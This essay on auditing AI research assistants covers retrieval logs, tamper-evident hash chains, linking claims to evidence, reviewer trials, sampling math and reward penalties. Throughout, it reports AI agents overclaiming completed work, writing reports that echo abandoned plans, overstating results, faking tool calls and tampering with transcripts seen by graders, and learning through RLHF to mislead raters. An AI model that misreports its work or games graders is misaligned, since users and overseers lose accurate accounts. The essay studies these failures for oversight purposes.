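In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 misdescribed its own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites this investigation as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined a different fault, in which a model's written reasoning leaves out what led to its answer. Checking a log can reveal a false claim about an action, but not that a stated reason is incomplete.

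Smyth and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on five tasks, such as checking a company's code for security flaws. They asked each agent to review a set of files and report how it had scoped the review. Together, the files were short enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model, so the test was lenient.

| What the agent did | Runs (of 1,140) |
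|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 (13%) |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading. Across the 12 models, the share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. OpenAI had reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

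The models' methods reports were misleading in different ways. When a review was incomplete, Opus 5's report always either disclosed the gap or falsely denied it. Grok 4.6's reports falsely denied the gap in eight reviews and did not mention it in 54. A program that checked only for false statements would have passed those 54, so a checker also needs to look for undisclosed gaps.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether the misreporting mattered. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users would at least have known that the review was incomplete.

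These rates may not apply to searches for evidence. The agents were reviewing files, and the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent searching the web has no fixed list of sources to finish, so it is more likely to overstate how thorough it was than to claim it read everything.

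Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents, as many deep research systems do, led them to open more files. It didn't make their reports of incomplete reviews more honest, and the share of misleading reports rose with the Claude models. One possible reason is that the agent writing the final report has to rely on what the other agents report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

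### Reports that follow the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. The agents' final reports mentioned about one in 11 actions. A summary can reasonably leave out most actions, but readers then can't reconstruct the work from it. A model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the log.

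They also measured whether a report resembled the agent's original plan more than what it did. If $R$ is the sequence of steps in the report, $P$ the plan and $L$ the log, then

$$C(R,X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L),$$

where LCS is the largest number of steps that appear in both sequences in the same order. Imagine that the assistant plans to search the web, search a trial register and read the results. It skips the register but reports all three steps. The report matches the plan completely and the log on two steps of three, so Rep is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The researchers' own measure used six broad types of action, which wouldn't separate a register search from a web search.

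In general, the reports didn't resemble the plan more than the log. But the further the agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. This is a problem for any assistant that writes a protocol before it searches, because its methods report is most likely to repeat the protocol when the assistant didn't follow it.

An agent can also draw too broad a conclusion from something it really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plug-in's start-up against a simulated service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Similarly, an assistant might misspell the extract's name when searching a trial register, get no results and report that the register contains no trials of it.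 A reader would need the exact query to see why that conclusion doesn't follow.

### What a retrieval log should contain

These failures suggest what the software should record.

| Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Exact query, search tool and settings | Whether the assistant searched the sources it names |
| Date and time | Whether it stored its plan before searching |
| Every result, in order, and the total available | Whether a missing trial was in the results, and how far down |
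| Errors and empty results | Whether a search failed or found nothing |
| Pages requested, and how much text reached the model | Whether it could have read a study "in full" |
| Stored copy of that text | Whether a quotation is accurate, even if the page changes later |
| Decision, stated reason, and who decided | Whether the assistant applied its criteria evenly, and whether a person took part |
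| How the run ended | Whether the assistant finished or ran out of time |

The log needs stored copies so that it can replay a search that nobody can rerun with the same results. Each copy should be the exact text the tool returned. Letting a model decide what to save can go wrong, as it did in PARIS, where the model's paraphrases replaced the abstracts in every later stage.

For systems with several agents, the log should also show what each agent passed to the next. Zabaleta and Lin say that authors should report, among other details, what information the agents share and how a run ends. In the PARIS review of AI tools, a list of papers at each handover would have shown where the two accepted papers disappeared.

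The software can record everything in the table except the stated reasons for decisions, which have to come from the model or a person. The log should label these reasons so that readers don't mistake a model's explanation for something the software observed. An approval should count as human only if a person entered it. Cruz and colleagues propose requiring a file written by a person before a review can continue.

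### How to detect a changed log

A developer could delete an embarrassing entry before anyone inspects the log. Software can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. With the common function SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives the same code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

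$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two texts. If a log has 40 entries and someone deletes entry 12, a failed query to a trial register, the last code will no longer match.

The developer could recalculate all the codes after deleting the entry, so someone else must hold the original last code. The assistant could print it under the answer, or the software could send it to an independent timestamping service. Anyone who later receives the log can recalculate the codes and check that the last one matches the original.

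This method detects changes made after the software issued the code, but it doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. The model must also be unable to write to the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident in which agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them. Some of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. A search provider's own record of the queries it received would give an auditor a second source to compare with the log.

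### What a log leaves out

An authentic log shows what the assistant did but not why. If a large trial was 14th in the results and the assistant never opened it, the assistant may have misread the snippet or stopped after ten results. A developer could test the first explanation by replaying the run with a clearer snippet, but a reader can't tell which is right from the log alone.

The log also doesn't show whether the model used what it read. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, even when all the lines needed to identify a planted defect had reached the model, agents reported the defect only 83% of the time. An assistant could likewise fetch a trial's full text and overlook the result.

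A more serious problem for evidence synthesis is that a log, like a list of exclusions, can't include what the search engine never returned. The only omissions readers can identify from it are the databases the assistant didn't search.

Logs can also be too long to read. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 800 runs of research agents, averaging 92 steps per run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found such records cumbersome to check. A program could do the checks that take no judgement, such as whether the log contains any PubMed query.

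Other claims take judgement to check, and a model may accept too many of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether agents' claims agreed with their logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found 66 of the claims supported, while the human check found 36. The two agreed on 55 of the 99, which gives a kappa of only 0.19. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents made false claims.

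Fei and colleagues tested a judge that could open the agents' code, data and reports. It found 81% of the failures that three experts had labelled in 50 runs, while a model that received only the transcript found 64%. The better judge also had a detailed rubric and could work in several steps, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain. But some failures can't be detected without the files, such as a reported result that the agent's code doesn't produce.

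### Links from claims to evidence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) argues that developers should concentrate less on recording actions and more on linking each claim to its evidence. It proposes that a system store a graph connecting sources to claims through steps of reasoning. Each source has an address, an excerpt and a timestamp, and each link records whether one item supports or contradicts another.

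The main example is the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its new method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system still reported that efficiency had improved. Although the logs recorded what it had run, independent evaluators spent hours working through them and the code to find out how it had reached that conclusion.

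The example supports the argument only partly. The evaluators found the error, and they needed the recorded costs to do it. A link from the word "efficiency" to those costs would probably have saved most of the time they spent. But the paper states a position and includes no experiment comparing how quickly people find errors with logs and with links.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily people can audit a system. The original answer about the herbal extract, which cites only the four small trials, would score well on them.

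| Measure | Definition | Result for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims that a reader can trace to a source | 100% |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 100% |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the system reports | Undefined, because the four trials agree |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | A few minutes |

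The measures cover only the sources that the system retrieved, so the six larger trials don't affect them. The third measure would help if the assistant had retrieved one of those trials and ignored it. That trial would conflict with each of the four small ones, and the assistant would score zero because it reported none of the four conflicts. If the assistant had seen only a snippet of the trial, the score would depend on whether the developer counted an unopened result as a source.

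*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, includes a similar check. It tests whether the research process supports a report's main conclusions, and whether the report includes the main findings of that process. The second test would catch an assistant that read about a trial that found no benefit and then left it out.

Readers who use links still have to trust the model to some extent, because any reasoning steps it writes in the graph are another account of its own behaviour. The excerpts are easier to trust, because a program can compare them with the stored copies in the retrieval log. Links are better for checking what an answer claims, and logs are better for checking how the assistant searched. An assistant that can offer only one should start with the log, because a careful reader can reconstruct the link between a claim and a cited page but not a list of search results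 that the software didn't save.

### Commercial secrets and private questions

Developers may object that publishing logs would help their competitors. Thousands of logs would show how a system divides up questions, which search services it uses and when it stops searching, and a rival could train its own model on them. Contracts with search providers may also forbid developers from republishing results.

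This argument is stronger against publishing every log than against showing users their own. A user who wants to know whether the assistant searched a trial register needs to see the queries, results and opened pages, not the developer's instructions to the model or its private reasoning. If a contract prevents the developer from showing even those records, the developer could let an independent auditor inspect a sample of complete logs. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer depend only on the model's account.

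Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish logs by default. Someone who asks about the herbal extract might mention that she is pregnant and takes a blood thinner, and the assistant might include both facts in its queries. Removing her name wouldn't necessarily protect her, because a series of unusual questions can identify a person. If the assistant can search her email or files, the log might also contain passages from them.

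The developer could give the log only to her, let her decide whether to share it, and delete its own copy after a fixed time. She could also hide a sensitive query without breaking the chain of codes if the chain contained, instead of each query's text, a code calculated from that text and some random characters. She could then share the log without that query's text or random characters. A reader would see that a query existed at that point and that nobody had changed the entry, but couldn't work out what she had asked.

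## Could human raters audit these reports?

A retrieval log helps only if someone compares it with the answer. Medical journals have faced a similar problem with human-written papers, and several have run randomised trials to see which checks improve reporting. The checks that took the least effort improved it very little.

### Checklists, reminders and extra reviewers

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a mandatory checklist for ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research, at the journal PLOS ONE. Their trial, IICARus, randomised 1,689 manuscripts. In one group, the journal told authors that they had to complete the checklist before review could continue, giving the page on which the manuscript covered each item. The other authors submitted as usual. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the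 manuscripts.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials. In one, reviewers of papers on randomised trials received an email listing ten important items that authors often report badly. In the other, reviewers of trial protocols received a similar list. The emails asked them to check each item and request anything missing.

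The trial most relevant to AI searches is *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues, 2025), which randomised 400 systematic reviews and similar manuscripts at three BMJ journals. For one group, the journals invited a librarian or information specialist as an additional peer reviewer. Assessors then examined the first revisions, using four PRISMA-S items and the ROBIS domain on finding and selecting studies.

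| Trial | Manuscripts assessed | Items adequately reported, with the extra step | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues, checklist for authors | 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) |
| Speich and colleagues, reminders for trial papers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, reminders for protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues, librarians | 166 | 4.4 points higher (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7) | |

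None of the 672 animal studies met all 38 parts of the ARRIVE checklist. The only part that clearly improved was the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% of manuscripts to 74.1%. However, 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group came with a completed checklist. A completed checklist was therefore weak evidence that the manuscript contained the information.

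Authors' general claims to follow a reporting standard are unreliable. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at 250 animal studies from 2018. Of these, 18 claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close. In *Updating Standards for Systematic Reviews*, Laine (2026) says that the common problems she sees as editor-in-chief of Annals of Internal Medicine include authors who claim to follow a standard but don't, and authors who don't report that they used AI.

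The reminders did change what reviewers wrote. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts. Reviewers who had received a reminder asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% for the others. But the difference of 8.0 percentage points fell to 4.2 among manuscripts that the journals later published, and to 2.6 when the researchers counted only requests that authors had carried out. Authors fixed only about 55% of the items that reviewers had criticised. A rater's objection to an AI answer would likewise achieve little if nobody had to act on it.

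The librarians may have had more influence on editors than on authors. Four months after the study, the journals had rejected 98 manuscripts in the librarian group and 70 in the other, a difference of 13.8 percentage points (3.9 to 23.8). In the revised manuscripts, the risk of bias in the searches was almost the same in both groups, although the interval (−13.7 to 14.6 points) does not rule out a moderate effect. The trial's preprint reports a 16-point improvement in one of the four PRISMA-S items, the dates of the search.

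Rethlefsen, Price and Schroter later surveyed librarians who had taken part in the trial (*Librarian and Information Specialist Perceptions of Peer Reviewing Systematic Reviews*). Of the 66 who answered, 39 believed they had influenced the authors' revisions and 44 believed they had influenced the editors. The trial's results fit the second belief better. For an AI developer, a check that stops bad answers from reaching users could be worth having even if it never improves the wording of the rest.

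### Checks by someone with that job

Giving one person the task of checking manuscripts and sending authors exact requests worked better. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open. For half of them, a researcher who knew the guideline for trial reports checked eight core items against the text and wrote a request for each gap. One request told authors to specify who had been blinded, because "double-blind" wasn't enough. Revised manuscripts in this group reported 1.43 more of the eight items (0.31 to 2.58). The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, and the trial was very small.

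An older trial, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), suggests the same. It tested adding a statistical reviewer to peer review and suggesting that the clinical reviewers use checklists. Adding the statistical reviewer improved the papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two studies of 152 manuscripts and found no clear effect of checklists (standardised mean difference 0.19, −0.22 to 0.61).

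The person checking does not need to be an expert if the questions are specific enough. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. After online training, each had up to 30 minutes to assess one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks every reporting item down into yes-or-no questions. The study compared their assessments with those of the journals' own peer reviewers, taking the judgement of two experienced systematic reviewers as correct.

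| | Novices with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items detected | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items correctly passed | 61% | 77% |
| Changed primary outcomes detected | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged primary outcomes correctly passed | 77% | 98% |

The comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to look for these particular faults, and the researchers counted it as approval when reviewers didn't mention one. But the novices did well at a task much like auditing an AI answer. To detect a changed outcome, they had to compare the manuscript with the trial's registry entry, as a rater might compare an answer with the plan stored before the search. They also raised many false alarms, which someone more experienced would have to sort out.

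### How many exclusions should a rater check?

Auditors of an AI answer have three questions to settle, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next.

| Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the counts add up? | A program that reads the log |
| Was each exclusion justified? | A person who knows the criteria and opens the source |
| What did the search never find? | Evidence from outside the log |

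No rater should spend time on the counts, which a program can add up from the log.

Exclusions take longer, so a rater would probably check a sample. In the earlier example of a search with 60 results, the assistant excluded 38 sources, 31 on title and snippet and seven after reading the page. Suppose that two of these exclusions were wrong and a rater checks ten of the 38 at random. The chance that the first wrong one is among the 28 left unchecked is 28/38, and the chance that the other one is too is then 27/37. The rater therefore picks at least one of them with probability

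$$1-\frac{28\times 27}{38\times 37}\approx 0.46.$$

This calculation assumes that the rater recognises every wrong exclusion they see. A rater who reads only the stated reason, "not about colds", may well accept a wrong exclusion, and even one who opens the paper may misjudge it. The last column of the table shows the chances for a rater who has a 50% chance of recognising each wrong exclusion.

| Exclusions checked | Finds at least one, if the rater recognises both | If the rater recognises each half the time |
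|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 25% |
| 20 | 78% | 46% |
| 30 | 96% | 63% |
| 38 | 100% | 75% |

Better judgement can therefore help as much as a larger sample. A careful rater who checks 10 exclusions does about as well as a careless one who checks 20.

Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence that a single answer has none. Even if eight of the 38 exclusions were wrong, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. Sampling works much better for judging a system across several answers. If five answers each had two wrong exclusions among 38, a careful rater who checked ten from each would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

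A rater who wants to catch errors in one particular answer should focus on the sources that matter most to it rather than sample at random. Of the 38 sources, perhaps a dozen describe trials of the extract, and the rest are shop pages and general articles. Wrongly excluding a trial does far more damage than wrongly excluding one of the others, so the rater could check all the trials and a few of the other sources. A word search of the log would find most of the trials but miss any that weren't described as trials in their snippets.

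### Known studies as a test

To detect trials that the search missed, a rater needs some knowledge of what exists, most simply a short list of relevant studies from another source. Checking a sample of exclusions can't reveal these trials, because the search never returned them.

In the original herbal extract answer, the assistant found four of the ten trials. Suppose a rater happens to know three of the ten, drawn at random. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten and only four ways to choose them from the assistant's four, so the chance that the assistant found all three is

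$$\binom{4}{3}\Big/\binom{10}{3}=\frac{4}{120}\approx 0.03.$$

A rater who knew of just three trials would have a 97% chance of noticing that something was missing. This is far more effective for the effort than checking the exclusions, but it depends on how the rater learned of the trials. If all three had come from the press, they would be among the four that the assistant found, and the answer would pass. A trial register is a better source for the list because it includes trials whether or not anyone writes about them.

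Developers can do the same on a larger scale by giving the assistant questions that finished systematic reviews have already answered and checking whether it finds the studies those reviews included. The log shows where each missing study was lost. If a review included 20 studies, and the assistant retrieved 12 of them and used nine, the search missed eight and the selection dropped three. These faults need different fixes, but a score based only on the final answer would not distinguish them.

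The test has to stop the assistant from finding the published review and copying its list of studies. Developers could block the review and every page that cites it, or use unpublished reviews. They should also have someone check any additional studies the assistant finds, because the review may be incomplete. An assistant scored against the asthma review that missed nine eligible trials would have lost marks for finding them.

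### Estimating what two searches both missed

For a new question, there may be no list of known studies. Two independent searches can still give an estimate of how many exist, using a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant studies, another finds 15, and ten appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's studies. If it also found half of all the studies that exist, its 15 must be half of the total, which is therefore 30. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ studies found and $m$ shared,

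$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30.$$

Together the searches found $20+15-10=25$ different studies, so about five are probably still missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval would extend to about 36 studies, so the searches could have missed anywhere from none to about 11.

The estimate is also sensitive to matching errors. If one search found two of the shared studies as preprints and the other found them as journal articles, a careless rater might count each version as a separate study. The overlap would then fall to eight and the estimate would rise to 37.5, so more than ten studies would appear to be missing instead of five.

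The most serious problem is that the searches may not be independent. Suppose two web searches for the herbal extract both return the four small trials that had press coverage. The estimate is $4\times 4/4=4$, which suggests that nothing is missing when six trials are missing. The more two searches favour the same studies, the more the method underestimates the total and the more complete their results look. Running one assistant twice would therefore be a poor use of the method. Pairing a web search with a medical database search would be better, though both would still favour published trials over unpublished ones.

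### How raters judge deep research reports

In practice, people who rate deep research reports usually read two reports on the same question and choose the better one, which is much simpler than any of these audits.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise, who agreed with each other on 68.44% of comparisons. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that combine text and images, three experts judged each pair and agreed 69.8% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of only about 0.37 and 0.40.

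Automated judges have similar trouble with single reports. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, a simple prompt matched the experts' majority preference on 61.2% of pairs, and the full evaluator matched it on 73.5%. But even the simple prompt's average scores for each system had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts'. Many unreliable judgements can produce a fairly reliable ranking of systems. Similarly, small samples of exclusions are more useful for assessing a system than for assessing one answer.

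Averaging can't correct a fault that every judge shares, though. If a missing trial leaves no trace in a report, a hundred raters who read only the report will all overlook it. Tuning a model to match human judges can give it the same blind spot. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's prompts until its scores for 120 reports closely matched those of three experts. The model's rankings then agreed with the experts' 61.11% of the time. Matching the experts' scores doesn't require a model to penalise omissions that the experts didn't notice.

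Researchers could measure this blind spot directly. *CompareDR* (2026) compares its automated judge with human preferences on 80 pairs of reports, and also tests the judge on reports with controlled changes in quality. Researchers could use similar changes to study omissions. They could take a complete report on the herbal extract, remove the six larger trials, adjust the conclusion, and ask raters which version they prefer. Half the raters could see only the reports, and the others could also see the logs or the results of a second search. The difference between the groups would show how much the extra material helps.

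AI assistance may help raters with the more routine work. In the AMSTAR study described earlier, a model could do some of a second rater's work, though the reviews were written by people and the list of questions was fixed. For an AI answer, an assistant could quote the criterion and the relevant passage for each exclusion, and the rater would then decide whether they conflict.

### When the audit becomes a training signal

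Ratings matter more once developers train on them. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite were early examples of systems trained partly on people's judgements of answers with quoted sources. Such judgements usefully reward answers that are supported by their quotations, but they do not reward a system for searching for evidence that would complicate its answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on approval can make a rater's job harder. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The models are now old, but raters still have to judge long reports in limited time.

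Developers still train on overall preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of reports, considering their usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the training data. A majority vote reduces the effect of one expert's carelessness, but it doesn't help when a report omits something and none of the experts can tell.

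Suppose a developer adds a methods note to the report and asks raters to reward a good one. The model can earn the reward most quickly by writing what a good note usually contains, such as a list of databases, a plausible number of exclusions and a modest paragraph on limitations. Actually searching a trial register takes more steps and brings no extra reward unless someone checks. And if raters prefer a note that doesn't mention trial registers to one that admits the model never searched them, training will teach the model to leave out the admission.

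Human authors had little incentive to fake their checklists in such detail, yet their checklists were unreliable. A better form probably won't solve the problem. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested writing templates with the reporting items built in and found no reliable evidence that they made articles more complete.

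### Penalties and the checks behind them

The obvious remedy is to penalise false statements, but a penalty works only if the auditors catch enough of them. Suppose the assistant gains $g$ points of reward by falsely claiming to have searched a trial register, and loses $L$ points if someone catches it. If auditors check a share $a$ of answers and recognise a false claim with probability $d$, the average gain from lying is

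$$(1-ad)\,g-ad\,L.$$

Lying is no longer worthwhile when the ratio of the penalty to the gain, $L/g$, exceeds $(1-ad)/(ad)$, where $a$ is the share of answers checked and $d$ is the share of false claims recognised in those answers. If raters check 5% of answers and recognise half of the false claims, then $ad=0.025$, and the penalty has to be more than 39 times the gain. If software compares every note with its log and catches 90% of false claims, a penalty of about a ninth of the gain is enough.

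Very large penalties also do harm when raters make mistakes. The novices in the COBPeer study wrongly flagged 39% of complete items. If raters made this mistake at a similar rate and the penalty were 39 times the gain, an assistant would do best to say as little as possible about its search. Developers would therefore also have to penalise an assistant for leaving out an important gap and reward it for plainly admitting one.

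The possible remedies differ mainly in how much human time they take and in whether they can reveal missing evidence.

| Remedy | Human time | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that compares the note with the log | Almost none | False counts, searches that never took place | Whether an exclusion was fair |
| Random deep audits | An hour or more for each sampled answer | How often a system makes serious errors | Most answers go unchecked |
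| Expert auditors | At least as long, and harder to find | Poor search terms, unsuitable criteria | Too expensive for everyday answers |
| Penalties for false reports | Only that of the checks behind them | Nothing by themselves | False claims that nobody detects |
| A second system that looks for omitted evidence | A few minutes to check what it finds | Studies that the first search missed | Studies that both searches miss |

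Kataoka and colleagues found that models applying a checklist can overlook many of the gaps in a report, so software should do only the comparisons that need no judgement.

Deep audits can be practical if they cover few answers. Blanco and colleagues needed 87 minutes for each manuscript, and at that rate auditing 100 answers out of 10,000 would take 145 hours. If none of the 100 had a serious omission, the rate of serious omissions across all 10,000 would probably be below 3%. The developer should draw the sample only after the assistant has finished, so that the assistant can't behave differently on the audited answers. The developer should also give the auditors access to databases that the assistant didn't use.

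The second system needs the same independence. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewer agents often work from the evidence the writer has collected, so they check whether a report is consistent with itself and miss earlier mistakes. A second system that received only the question and the eligibility criteria, and searched different sources, would avoid this. It should return candidate studies and leave the verdict to a person. The developer could reward it for each eligible study that the first system missed and penalise it for each irrelevant one, since otherwise it could flood the rater with suggestions. The overlap between the studies found by the two systems would also provide the data for capture–recapture.

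For the herbal extract, such a system might search a trial register and return seven candidates, including the six larger trials. A rater could read the abstracts and confirm in about ten minutes that those six tested the same extract in adults with colds.
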